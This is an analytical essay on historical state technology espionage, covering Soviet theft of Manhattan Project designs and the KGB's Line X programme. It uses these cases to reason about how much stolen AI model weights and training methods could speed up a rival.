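# Historical state technology espionage and what it implies for stolen AI weights and training methods

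## Technology espionage and how its effect is measured

Technology espionage is the covert acquisition, by or for a state, of technical information or products that their owners try to withhold. In the sixth century, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China to the Byzantine Empire, probably inside bamboo canes, and helped break the Chinese monopoly on silk. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, call this possibly the earliest recorded case of industrial espionage by a state. In the best-known modern case, spies passed secrets of the wartime American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. Likely targets now include the model weights and training methods of AI companies.

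It is often fairly easy to establish that a state stole something, but much harder to work out how much the theft sped it up, because that requires a counterfactual estimate of what the state would have achieved, and when, without the stolen material. The acceleration is the difference between the date the state actually reached a capability and the counterfactual date.

### What counts as espionage

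Some writers use "industrial espionage" for companies spying on competitors and "economic espionage" for spying on behalf of governments, but Glitz and Meyersson follow German practice and use "industrial espionage" for the work of East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes a similar distinction in American law. A thief who intends to benefit a foreign government commits economic espionage, while one who intends to benefit anyone else at the owner's expense commits theft of trade secrets (Congressional Research Service, *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, 2024). For both crimes, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others cannot readily get it by proper means.

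States also obtain much foreign technology legitimately. They buy machines, pay for licences that often come with the owner's help, read journals and attend conferences. The CIA listed lawful purchases and visits by scientists among the Soviet Union's channels, alongside clandestine operations and the unlawful diversion of goods from approved destinations. Diversion belongs with espionage because a buyer who hides the real customer behind a front company is covertly acquiring something that someone is trying to withhold.

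The total number of documents a spy agency collects can overstate how much protected information it obtained. The US Office of the Secretary of Defense, in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), estimated that about 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 Western documents reaching Moscow each year were unclassified, and that only 10 to 20 percent of those unclassified documents were under other corporate or government controls. On those figures, more than 70,000 documents a year were open to anyone. But about three quarters of the items the Soviets judged most significant to their military research had probably been under some form of Western control.

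Hiring is harder to classify. An engineer who changes employers is entitled to take her skills with her, but not her old employer's confidential files. States also recruit openly. China's National High-end Foreign Experts Recruitment Plan seeks technical staff and managers in senior positions at well-known foreign companies, according to *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank. Such a programme becomes espionage when someone asks the recruit to bring secrets.

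Reverse engineering means working out how to make a product by taking apart and measuring an example of it. It is not theft when the product is bought openly, but it often follows a theft. In the early 1980s the Soviets covertly acquired an American machine for testing memory chips and copied its design. According to the Pentagon, this saved them several hundred man-years of development.

Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that are set during training. They are enough to run the model, given suitable software and hardware, and a thief can copy them exactly because they are stored as computer files. Training methods are the code, data preparation, settings and know-how that developers use to produce weights. Some of this is in files, and some is in employees' heads.

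Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run models. It comes from chips and electricity, so nobody can acquire it by copying a file. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, without access to the second model's weights. It is closer to reverse engineering than to stealing a blueprint, and it counts as espionage only if the people collecting the outputs are working covertly for a state and against the developer's wishes.

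### From a theft to a gain

Lindsay and Cheung (2015), in *From Exploitation to Innovation*, divide the path from spying to benefit into acquisition, absorption and application. It is easier to see where a theft can stall if the path is divided into six steps: collection, delivery, evaluation, reproduction, large-scale production, and further improvement.

Soviet weapon designers told the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw arms development, what Western hardware or documents they wanted. The commission passed approved requests to the intelligence services and other collectors. These collectors met about a third of the requests each year, in full or in part.

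Delivering stolen documents used to be laborious. Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and Boeing sentenced in the United States in 2010, had 250,000 pages of sensitive documents in his house, enough to fill nearly four filing cabinets. The US Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011) calculated that the same material would fit on one compact disc.

When stolen material is easier to deliver, evaluators have more of it to assess. They must decide what each item is, whether it is genuine and who could use it. Stasi evaluators catalogued each arrival by keyword and sent it to state enterprises or research institutes for further assessment. Much material never gets past this stage. Military research projects used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents that the Soviet programme collected. Lindsay (2015), in *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, argued that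 Chinese agencies faced the same difficulty on a larger scale, with too much data and too many barriers between departments, and that China struggled to turn even lawfully obtained foreign data into an advantage. That judgement was about China a decade ago and may not hold for a recipient that is better organised or has better tools for sorting documents.

Reproduction means making one working copy. The Pentagon expected this to become harder for the Soviets as chips grew more complex, because a copyist would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and master the manufacturing process. Producing many copies is a separate problem. The Pentagon thought the Soviets were sound in basic research but weak in the engineering needed to turn an advanced device into military hardware that factories could make in large numbers. A recipient that can mass-produce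 a stolen technology still has only what the owner had at the time of the theft. If it can't improve the technology itself, it must steal again when the owner develops something better.

Much of the difficulty in the later steps comes from the kind of knowledge involved. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and a competent stranger can then use, such as a drawing, a formula or a computer program. Spies are good at collecting it. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Case studies of laboratories and weapons programmes cover how tacit knowledge spreads or fails to spread.

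Absorptive capacity is a recipient's ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge. A recipient builds it mostly by doing its own research, so two countries that steal the same file can gain very different amounts from it.

Stolen material can also help a recipient that does not copy the technology. The Pentagon listed avoiding major pitfalls among the benefits that Soviet military research drew from Western material. Evidence that a rival's approach works may also save a laboratory from spending years on one that does not.

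### Time saved, resources saved, gap narrowed

Time saved is the most direct measure of how much espionage accelerated a programme. Soviet industry estimated that documents on the fire-control radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved it about five years. Although the date the Soviet radar was ready is on record, nobody could observe when it would have been ready without the documents. The estimate therefore depends on a judgement about how long the engineers would have needed, and whether they would have reached the same design, a worse one, or a different one that did the job.

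Resources saved are the money, labour and equipment that the recipient no longer has to spend. American law uses a version of this measure to set fines. An organisation convicted of economic espionage can be fined up to $10 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is larger, and that value includes the research and design costs that the organisation avoided, as PolicyRisk notes in *Economic Espionage* (2026). An avoided cost is a saving only if the recipient would otherwise have paid it, and often it would not have. Western material led the Soviets to start several hundred new research projects each year on topics they had not been considering, so some acquisitions must have increased spending. Espionage can also do less visible harm to the recipient. Glitz and Meyersson found that East German espionage tended to crowd out ordinary research, which builds absorptive capacity.

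The share of the cost that a thief saves can differ from the share of the work stolen. Engineers building the F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last 10 percent of the work accounted for 40 percent of the project's cost, according to an article in The Washington Post. A thief with complete documents for the first 90 percent of the work would have saved at most 60 percent of the cost.

Gap narrowed is the change in the recipient's distance from the technological frontier, the best performance anyone has reached in a field at a given time. The raw gap can mislead because the frontier moves. Suppose a rival's factories are half as productive as the leader's, and are still half as productive after ten years of spying. If they would have slipped to 40 percent of the leader's productivity without the spying, it raised their relative productivity by ten percentage points, even though the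 gap did not change.

In the published version of their study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Such a figure cannot be converted into years saved, and because it averages over many industries, it does not show how much any one weapon or product owed to theft.

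### The bottleneck rule

Overlapping project steps also complicate estimates of time saved. In a hypothetical weapon project, design takes 3 years and producing a special material takes 4. Two teams do this work in parallel, and assembly takes another half year after both finish. The project therefore takes 4.5 years, which is 4 years for the material plus half a year for assembly. The material is the bottleneck, the slowest necessary step, which determines the finishing date.

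| What the spies obtain | Design (years) | Material (years) | Assembly (years) | Total (years) | Time saved (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | – |
| Design documents | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Some help with the material | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| The full recipe for the material | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Design documents and the full recipe | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

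Stealing the design takes two years off the design work but does not shorten the programme, because the designers then have to wait for the material. Help that cuts the time needed to make the material to three years shortens the programme by one year. Stealing the full recipe for the material also saves only one year, because the design work then takes longest. But stealing both the design and the recipe saves three years. Adding up the time each theft saved on its own step can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the time the programme saved, and a theft that looks worthless may become valuable after the next one.

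The rule also explains why a claim of large savings can be true and still be weak evidence of acceleration. In the second row of the table, for example, the state did save two years of designers' wages.

Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, told reporters in 1985 that Western technology was advancing Soviet military programmes by several years. Of some 5,000 Soviet projects that benefited each year, he said, 27 percent had research stages eliminated or significantly shortened and 66 percent had their technical level raised (Los Angeles Times, 1985). But his department's paper put the basic time for fielding advanced Soviet weapons at "about the same" as before. Bottlenecks in testing or in the factories could explain this. The Soviets could also have used the saved time to develop more ambitious weapons, which would have taken longer still without Western help. In that case the acceleration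 was real, but comparing fielding times before and after would not show it. The published figures do not distinguish between the two explanations.

### The witnesses and their interests

Almost every figure for the effect of a theft comes from someone with a reason to prefer a high number or a low one.

Spy agencies and the officials who work with them tend to claim large savings, because savings justify their budgets. In the Soviet case, the ministries that had asked for Western material also evaluated it, and their totals went to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers generally inflated savings to enhance their own role. It still judged these estimates conservative, because they probably left out capital costs. That is a fair point about accounting, but it doesn't show whether, without the Western material, the research would have taken as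 long as the managers supposed.

The recipient's scientists have the opposite interest. If the design came from abroad, much of the credit goes to the spies, so the scientists have reason to remember the stolen papers as a check on results they already had. Some may be sincerely mistaken, because an intelligence agency protecting its sources has reason not to tell engineers where a useful hint came from.

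Victims' reports can understate or overstate their losses. Companies may not discover a theft for years, and those that do often keep quiet for fear of alarming investors and customers. When companies value the loss, some count what the information cost to develop and others count the future profits they expect to lose, and the two figures can differ enormously. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive concluded in 2011 that no reliable estimates of the monetary cost existed. Yet *US Official Singles Out China, Russia on Cyber-Spying* (2011), an ABC News report on the release of that assessment, gave an official estimate of about $50 billion in losses for 2009. *US agency identifies China and Russia as primary cyberespionage threats*, by the law firm DWW, cited a figure of up to $398 billion a year from the same office.

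Governments that want tighter export controls also have a reason to give high estimates. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited estimates presented to Congress that Western technology had saved the Soviet Union far more than $100 billion in military research and development. The Soviets themselves counted 1.4 billion roubles in saved research costs for 1976 to 1980, or roughly $2.2 billion at the rate the Pentagon used for such work. The two figures cover different periods and ranges of material, so neither refutes the other, but the differences in scope would have to be very large to explain a more than fortyfold gap.

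Even an accurate figure for the victim's loss does not measure the thief's gain. A company can lose a contract to a rival that learned its price but nothing about its technology, and a state can steal a design worth billions and fail to build it. Court records have the same limitation, because American prosecutors must prove that a defendant intended someone to benefit, but not that anyone did. They charged Chung with possessing documents for China's benefit, but not with handing them over.

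The Soviet programme had a strong incentive to present the documents it collected as indispensable, so its admission that four out of five went unused in military research is more credible than its totals for roubles saved.

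## The Soviet atomic bomb in historians' reconstructions

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The bomb was a copy of an American design that spies had taken from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic weapons. Historians can now trace the theft from the spies to the Soviet designers, using decrypted Soviet cables, notes from the KGB's archives, Soviet government papers and the designers' recollections. They usually estimate that espionage brought the Soviet test forward by two or three years, but at least one doubts that it saved any time. The answer depends largely on whether the project was held up by the lack of a design or by the lack of fissile material.

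### Two materials and two designs

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them, releasing more neutrons. One such material is uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. Separating it takes enormous plants because the different forms of uranium, called isotopes, are chemically almost identical. The other material is plutonium, which forms in a nuclear reactor that runs on natural uranium. Chemists can then extract it from the used fuel.

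The simplest bomb, the gun design, fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. Neither piece can sustain an explosive chain reaction by itself, but together they exceed the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain one. The Hiroshima bomb worked this way. Plutonium from a reactor does not work in a gun because it gives off stray neutrons that start the reaction too early, and the reaction then blows the pieces apart before much of the material has split.

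The Nagasaki bomb used implosion instead. Conventional explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it from every side at once. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts the material needed to a quarter. The hard part is squeezing the ball evenly, which takes carefully shaped charges and detonators that all fire together.

Implosion mattered especially to the Soviet Union because its uranium ore was low-quality. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, drawing on the historian Michael Gordin, reports that the Western allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality ore. Soviet ore was good enough for making plutonium in a reactor, but separating enough uranium-235 for a gun bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Plutonium was therefore the quicker route, and because a plutonium bomb needed implosion, stealing the design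 also eased the shortage of material.

### What each spy delivered

Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The evidence for what each spy contributed is very uneven.

Klaus Fuchs, who confessed in 1950, is the best documented of the Soviet spies. He was a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain, joined its bomb research and moved in 1944 to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. He gave the Soviets an account of implosion and a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on David Holloway's history of the Soviet project. A decrypted cable of April 1945 shows that he also reported on an electromagnetic method of separating uranium isotopes. Before Los Alamos,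 he had worked out the theory of the control system for the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which also separated uranium isotopes. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, notes that very few senior researchers knew so much about both the weapon and the production of its material.

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets the implosion design independently of Fuchs. A May 1945 cable shows that he also reported on isotope separation. Receiving the same design from two people reassured Moscow that the FBI had not planted it as disinformation.

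David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, knew the shapes of the explosive charges and how the laboratory cast them, and handed over part of the bomb's triggering mechanism. Carr thinks this information was of interest but limited in scope. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, supplied data on the Chalk River reactor and 162 micrograms of uranium-235. Russell McNutt supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge, and an unidentified spy supplied data on plutonium.

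George Koval, an American-born officer of Soviet military intelligence, worked at Oak Ridge and at a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that prepared polonium for the bomb's trigger. Russia posthumously named him a Hero of the Russian Federation in 2007. His access is well established, but claims about how much his reports helped rest largely on Russian official statements.

Oscar Seborer is an even clearer case of good evidence that someone spied but poor evidence of what he took. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reconstructs his story from FBI files. Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had acted as his intermediary, told a friend who was an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". Needleman was not a physicist, and no record shows what Seborer delivered. Seborer was a technician whose group at Los Alamos worked on the circuit that fired the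 detonators. The New York Times suggested in 2020 that he probably knew more than the other three spies at the laboratory. Carr rejects this because Seborer's job gave him little access to weapons physics and none to the production of uranium or plutonium.

Much of this evidence comes from Venona, an American project that decrypted Soviet intelligence cables from the 1940s. Venona led investigators to Fuchs in 1949, when the Soviets no longer needed the bomb design he had given them. It also identified Hall as a spy, but he denied everything, and the US government could not prosecute him without revealing that it had read the cables. The public learned about him only when the government released the cables in 1995. A few years earlier, KGB officers had published memoirs describing a Los Alamos spy called "Perseus". Klehr and Haynes concluded that Soviet or Russian intelligence had invented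 Perseus to protect Hall, so even the memoirs of the officers involved are unreliable evidence about who supplied what.

Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that the Manhattan Project's security officers listened to telephone calls and read mail, yet caught no spy at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, said after the war that his officers had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions more than on disloyal staff. He was also anxious to keep Congress from discovering the project's huge budget. The FBI and army intelligence, which disliked each other, were both responsible for catching spies. The project also needed the best physicists it could find, and many of the world's best sympathised with the Soviet Union.

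### The material inside the Soviet project

Soviet physicists could easily understand what the spies sent. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes their prewar research. In 1939 and 1940, Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich published calculations for a chain reaction in uranium, and two colleagues discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. But most Soviet scientists expected practical uses of atomic energy to be at least 15 to 20 years away, and the research stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941.

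That September, Moscow received a report from London that Britain was planning to build a bomb. Stalin thought the early reports were disinformation meant to divert scarce resources from the war. He approved a small project only in February 1943, with the physicist Igor Kurchatov as its scientific director.

Kurchatov wrote in March 1943 that the intelligence had provided important guidelines for Soviet research and made it possible to bypass many laborious stages of the work. In another memorandum that month, he drew attention to fragmentary remarks about using a reactor to produce a bomb material other than uranium-235. These remarks, together with papers that American physicists had published before wartime secrecy covered the subject, led him to consider plutonium.

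Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his information came from. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he proposed promising lines of research and offered ideas in seminars, and the physicists then investigated them for themselves. Some of them may have sincerely believed that the stolen ideas were the project's own.

Despite the intelligence, Kurchatov's laboratory had just 74 employees in April 1944, only 25 of them scientists. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union spend heavily on work with no future. That September, Kurchatov wrote to Beria that the state of the uranium work was "completely unsatisfactory".

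Stalin gave the atomic project priority after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On 20 August 1945 he put Beria in charge of a Special Committee with power over every ministry, and he told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. The project could draw on the country's best engineers and on prison labour. The CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on it. Holloway thinks espionage would have played an even greater role if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to it during the war. They had held accurate reports for almost four years but had committed few resources to acting on them until the bombing.

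Beria's committee also had to decide whether to follow the American design. Khariton, who led the design work, described the argument in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Andrew Higgins's interview with him in The Independent. Soviet physicists were already working on their own bomb and were reluctant to put it aside. The eminent physicist Peter Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in November 1945 that the American way was long and expensive and that Soviet scientists should find their own. But relations with the United States were getting worse, and the American design had already worked. Stalin chose to follow the American path as closely as possible because he thought it would be the fastest and most reliable.

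The physicists still had to do the calculations even though they were copying. The spies had sent sketches without all of the supporting mathematics, and Khariton's team had to "do all the sums ourselves" to check that the material was genuine. They were careful because leading scientists believed that a failed test might cost them their lives.

The test of the copied American bomb succeeded. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design, which Khariton said was much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful. The Soviet physicists had therefore not become dependent on stolen designs, even though they at first gave priority to copying one.

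### Uranium and plutonium set the date

Before the war, Soviet physicists had hardly any uranium. In November 1942 the government ordered uranium mining to begin, and from 1943 a mine in Tajikistan was supposed to yield 4 tons of uranium salts a year. Kurchatov's first reactor, F-1, eventually held about 45 tonnes of uranium, which the mine would have needed more than a decade to supply at the planned rate.

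Germany supplied much of the difference. Soviet search teams, including Khariton, followed the army there in 1945 and found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide. Kurchatov later told Khariton that this had saved about a year. The Soviets took the oxide as occupiers, so that year does not belong in an estimate of what espionage achieved. An estimate that simply compares the Soviet programme with a slower hypothetical one can easily include it by mistake.

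The F-1 reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946. It produced only tiny amounts of plutonium, but it gave the physicists the experience they needed for a production reactor. That reactor needed roughly 150 tonnes of uranium and started up in the Urals in June 1948. A neighbouring plant began extracting plutonium from its fuel around the end of that year, and by the summer of 1949 there was enough for one bomb. Khariton put the amount in the first bomb at 6.5 kilograms and suggested that a shortage of plutonium left the Soviet Union with no bombs between the tests of 1949 and 1951.

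Khariton received the sketches of the implosion bomb in the summer of 1945, four years before the plutonium was ready. The test followed within a few months of the first usable metal, so plutonium was the bottleneck in the programme as it actually ran. The stolen design may still have brought the test forward, but only if a purely Soviet design would have taken longer than four years.

Espionage could also have helped with the bottleneck. Kurchatov's early interest in plutonium came partly from it, and the reactor data may have prevented some mistakes. But Wellerstein judges that the Soviets had to work out for themselves most of how to produce bomb material. The documents on separating uranium-235 cannot have brought the 1949 test forward, because that bomb used plutonium, though they may have been useful for later weapons.

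### The Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, a technical history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Some officials thought a democratic public was entitled to know about such a weapon, and some thought the Soviets would soon learn most of the report's contents anyway. Groves also wanted a clear line between what people could and could not discuss, because tens of thousands of former employees and a growing number of journalists might otherwise disclose far more.

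Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), argues that the Smyth Report was more useful to the Soviets than Groves supposed. Groves was guarding advanced technical details, while his critics worried that a general outline of the American programme would save a rival time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes Gordin's view that the critics were "more right than wrong". The report showed how large the effort had been and hinted at which methods might succeed. Soviet managers could use it as a checklist of the problems in separating isotopes, and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers new to the field. Unlike the spies' reports, it could be given to people without access to intelligence.

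The Smyth Report, the American government's published account of the bomb project, deliberately left out some information, including implosion. The spies' material filled some of these gaps, so the two sources were more useful together than separately. But even without spies, the Soviet Union would have had the report and would have known from Hiroshima that atomic bombs worked. The right comparison for measuring the effect of espionage is therefore a Soviet programme with the report and that knowledge but no spies. A comparison with a programme that knew nothing about the American project would credit the spies with what the Americans had published or demonstrated themselves.

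### How much earlier?

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway wrote that the best estimates were that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. He reasoned that the country already had good schools of physics and radiochemistry and competent engineers, and that its research in 1939–41 had gone a long way towards establishing the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. These strengths explain why the delay would not have been very long, but not why the date would have been 1951 or 1952 rather than, say, 1950. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* treats the estimate as an expert's judgement rather than the output of a model, which seems right.

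Khariton told Higgins that the stolen plans had brought the test forward by "two or three years". He knew the programme from the inside, and he had reason to give a lower figure, since he was angry at former KGB officers who credited spies with the later hydrogen bomb. But he was recalling events from more than forty years earlier. His estimate agrees with Holloway's, but the two may not be independent, because Holloway interviewed many of the leading people in the Soviet programme.

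In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, was responsible for the first bomb. A companion article, *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), reports that they pointed to Soviet nuclear research from before 1941. This is consistent with Khariton's figure of two or three years, because a programme can do nearly all of the work itself and still finish years earlier because it knew which design to build.

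The Russian Foreign Intelligence Service took a similar position, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*. Its deputy head, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, acknowledged that Soviet scientists had used information from the KGB but insisted that they had done most of the work themselves. He argued that they could not have understood or assessed the intelligence unless they were already close to the answers. This went against the service's interest in claiming credit, but Trubnikov was also denying allegations that a famous Western physicist had helped the KGB, which may have given him another reason to stress Soviet science. He did not estimate how much time the intelligence saved.

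American surprise at the 1949 test is a poor measure of how much espionage sped up the Soviet bomb. According to the foreword to Shamberg's study, US strategy had assumed the Soviets were about a decade from a usable weapon. Much of the error in that forecast came from underestimating Soviet science and industry, and would have existed without espionage.

Gordin doubts that the stolen data saved the Soviets time, because they checked, rechecked and adapted it, which he thinks may have taken as long as working without it. He does accept that the data saved them a great deal of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, and this is surely true of a design that has already been exploded. Even if the checking took as much labour as the theft had saved, it need not have delayed the test, because Khariton's team had about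 four years to do it while other people produced the plutonium.

Wellerstein gives no figure for the time or effort saved. He thinks it is quite difficult to quantify because the Soviets did not entirely trust the information and redid all of the work independently. That is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but it doesn't show that the saving was small.

The Soviet design of 1951 is the closest thing to direct evidence of when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without espionage, and it is ambiguous. It fits Holloway's date and shows that Soviet physicists could design a better bomb than the American one. But they had spent years giving priority to the copy. Without the copy, they would have concentrated on their own design from 1945 and might have tested it before 1951. They had also learned from the copy and its test, and without that experience they might have needed longer.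 Nobody knows the size of either effect, so espionage could plausibly have sped up the Soviet bomb by two or three years, or by a year or less.

### Why certainty saves time

Removing uncertainty saves time on average if the uncertain step might have become the bottleneck, so Gordin's distinction between saving time and removing uncertainty is less sharp than it sounds.

Suppose that producing the material takes 4 years and that designers work in parallel. Without intelligence, the design is equally likely to take 3 years or 6, depending on whether the designers choose a good approach at the start. The bomb requires both the material and the design, so it is ready after 4 years in the first case and 6 in the second, an average of 5 years. A stolen design that is certain to take 3 years to check and build reduces this to 4 years, saving one year on average.

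In this example, the stolen design is no faster than the designers' own best case, so the theft saves nothing in the half of possible histories where they would have been lucky anyway. In the other half, it saves two years. A historian who looks only at what happened afterwards cannot tell whether the designers would have been lucky without the theft.

The saving also depends on how long the material takes:

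| Material (years) | Expected wait, design takes 3 or 6 years | Wait, design certainly takes 3 years | Average saving (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The longer it takes to produce the bomb material, the less a design known to work is worth. If the material takes 6 years, even unlucky designers finish before it is ready. The Soviet case resembles the middle of the table, with about four years between the decision to start an all-out bomb program and the first plutonium. How much time the American sketches saved therefore depends on how likely Soviet designers were to need much more than four years without them. The designers were strong physicists, but implosion was difficult, and they could not have known in advance that a given version would work.

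Using a design that had already worked in New Mexico also made a failed test less likely, an advantage that the table leaves out. Plutonium was so scarce that a failure would have used up material that had taken months to produce. Some writers also connect the Soviet bomb's earlier arrival with Stalin's decision to support the North Korean invasion of 1950.

### The hydrogen bomb

Fuchs also gave the Soviets flawed information on the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. When he left the American programme in 1946, physicists at Los Alamos were still trying to make a weapon they called the Super. They hoped that an atomic bomb would ignite one end of a mass of hydrogen fuel and that the reaction would spread through the rest, but the reaction doesn't spread. In 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a design that worked,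 in which an atomic bomb strongly compresses the fuel. Teller contributed the idea of using the bomb's radiation to compress it.

The New York Times' *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted* (1990) reported that nuclear experts Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews called the hydrogen bomb secrets known to Fuchs "worse than worthless". Khariton agreed that the information was all wrong. Both he and Holloway credit the Soviets with developing their hydrogen bomb independently.

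Calling Fuchs's hydrogen bomb intelligence "worthless" probably goes too far. In 1948 he passed on a proposal that he and the mathematician John von Neumann had written two years earlier. It included the idea of using radiation to compress a small amount of fuel, but only as a better way of igniting the Super, the early American hydrogen bomb design. Beria ordered Kurchatov and other leading figures to study it. They found some of its ideas new and used it to argue for a full Soviet hydrogen bomb programme, more than a year before the country tested its first atomic bomb. The document did not contain a working design, but it helped persuade the government that the Americans were serious and that the work should start.

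The episode also makes the physicists' laborious checking of the atomic bomb data look more sensible. The implosion sketches turned out to be trustworthy, but Fuchs was just as sincere about the Super when he passed on the mistakes of the laboratory he was spying on. A recipient that worries only about deliberate disinformation can still waste years on a rival's honest errors.

Fuchs's confession in January 1950 also influenced President Truman's decision to speed up the American hydrogen bomb programme, according to The New York Times. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device, which was the size of a small building, in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb three years later, in 1955, without a stolen design. Matching the American atomic bomb had taken it four years, even with a stolen design. This comparison does not show that the earlier theft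 was useless, because by 1955 the Soviet Union had reactors, trained staff and experience of building nuclear weapons. The length of a gap is therefore a poor measure of the value of espionage.

Hirsch and Mathews suggested that the Soviets may have learned the secret of compression from radioactive fallout from the 1952 test, since the mix of isotopes in the debris would have shown how strongly the fuel had been compressed. Hans Bethe, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, believed this but said he could not prove it. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet weapon, said the Soviets had taken a great interest in the fallout but denied that they had learned from it how to build the bomb.

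## KGB Line X in its own records

During the 1970s the Soviet Union ran a permanent programme to acquire Western technology, and every year its officials added up what they had collected and how much money it had saved. Western governments learned of these accounts in 1981, when a KGB engineer began passing them to French intelligence. States rarely put their own figures on what their espionage was worth. But these figures cover requests, research projects and roubles, so they do not show when a weapon was ready or when it would have been ready without the theft.

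### How a request became a reported saving

In 1970 the Soviet leadership created Directorate T within the KGB's foreign intelligence service to collect Western science and technology. Its operating arm, Line X, worked from lists of what Soviet industry wanted.

The requests came mostly from design bureaus in twelve industries, from aviation to petrochemicals. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) ranked the requests it approved, set a spending limit for each and chose the collectors. It had about half a billion roubles a year to buy documents and single pieces of hardware. The ministers who ran the main defence industries sat on the commission, so the programme's customers had a large say in its priorities.

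The Office of the Secretary of Defense published some of these requests in its 1985 white paper. In the late 1970s, three ministries wanted memory for a cruise missile's computer. The VPK ranked this request A-1, "most critical", because engineers needed the memory to solve a problem in producing a future weapon. It gave the job to the KGB with a spending limit of 170,000 roubles. For the American memory-chip tester that the Soviets later copied, the VPK set a limit of 4.5 million roubles and a code of B-1, meaning the tester would substantially cut the time and cost of producing new weapons. The A codes are the closest thing in these records to a label for bottlenecks.

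Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. They posed as science attachés, trade officials or "acceptance engineers", who inspected goods at Western companies with Soviet contracts. Some joined visiting delegations. One Soviet guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

Line X is the best-known part of the system but was not the largest. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, had about 1,500 officers abroad, all expected to collect technical material. The Pentagon estimated that, for five important defence ministries, the GRU probably met two to ten times as many requests as the KGB. East European services also helped. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, worked for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981, and the Pentagon credited him with advancing Soviet technology by about five years.

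Much of the material was public, but the intelligence services had a part in about 90 percent of the acquisitions that the Soviets considered most significant to military research. The Academy of Sciences and two state committees, which mostly collected openly, supplied only about 5 percent of those acquisitions, although they met about 20 percent of the requests that collectors fully satisfied.

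A second programme, run by the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services, bought Western equipment in bulk for Soviet production lines. Much of the trade was illegal. Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, at one time had more than 75 companies he could use to disguise purchases. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

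### What Vetrov handed over

Vladimir Vetrov evaluated what Line X collected for Directorate T, so he could see the whole programme. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) traces his link with French intelligence to 1970, when he crashed a car while drunk in Paris. Jacques Prévost, a French electronics executive with ties to the country's counter-espionage service, helped him hide the accident from Soviet officials. Ten years later, disillusioned with Soviet life and perhaps resentful of the KGB, Vetrov contacted Prévost and offered to spy. He passed papers to the wife of a French military attaché by swapping shopping baskets with her in a Moscow market.

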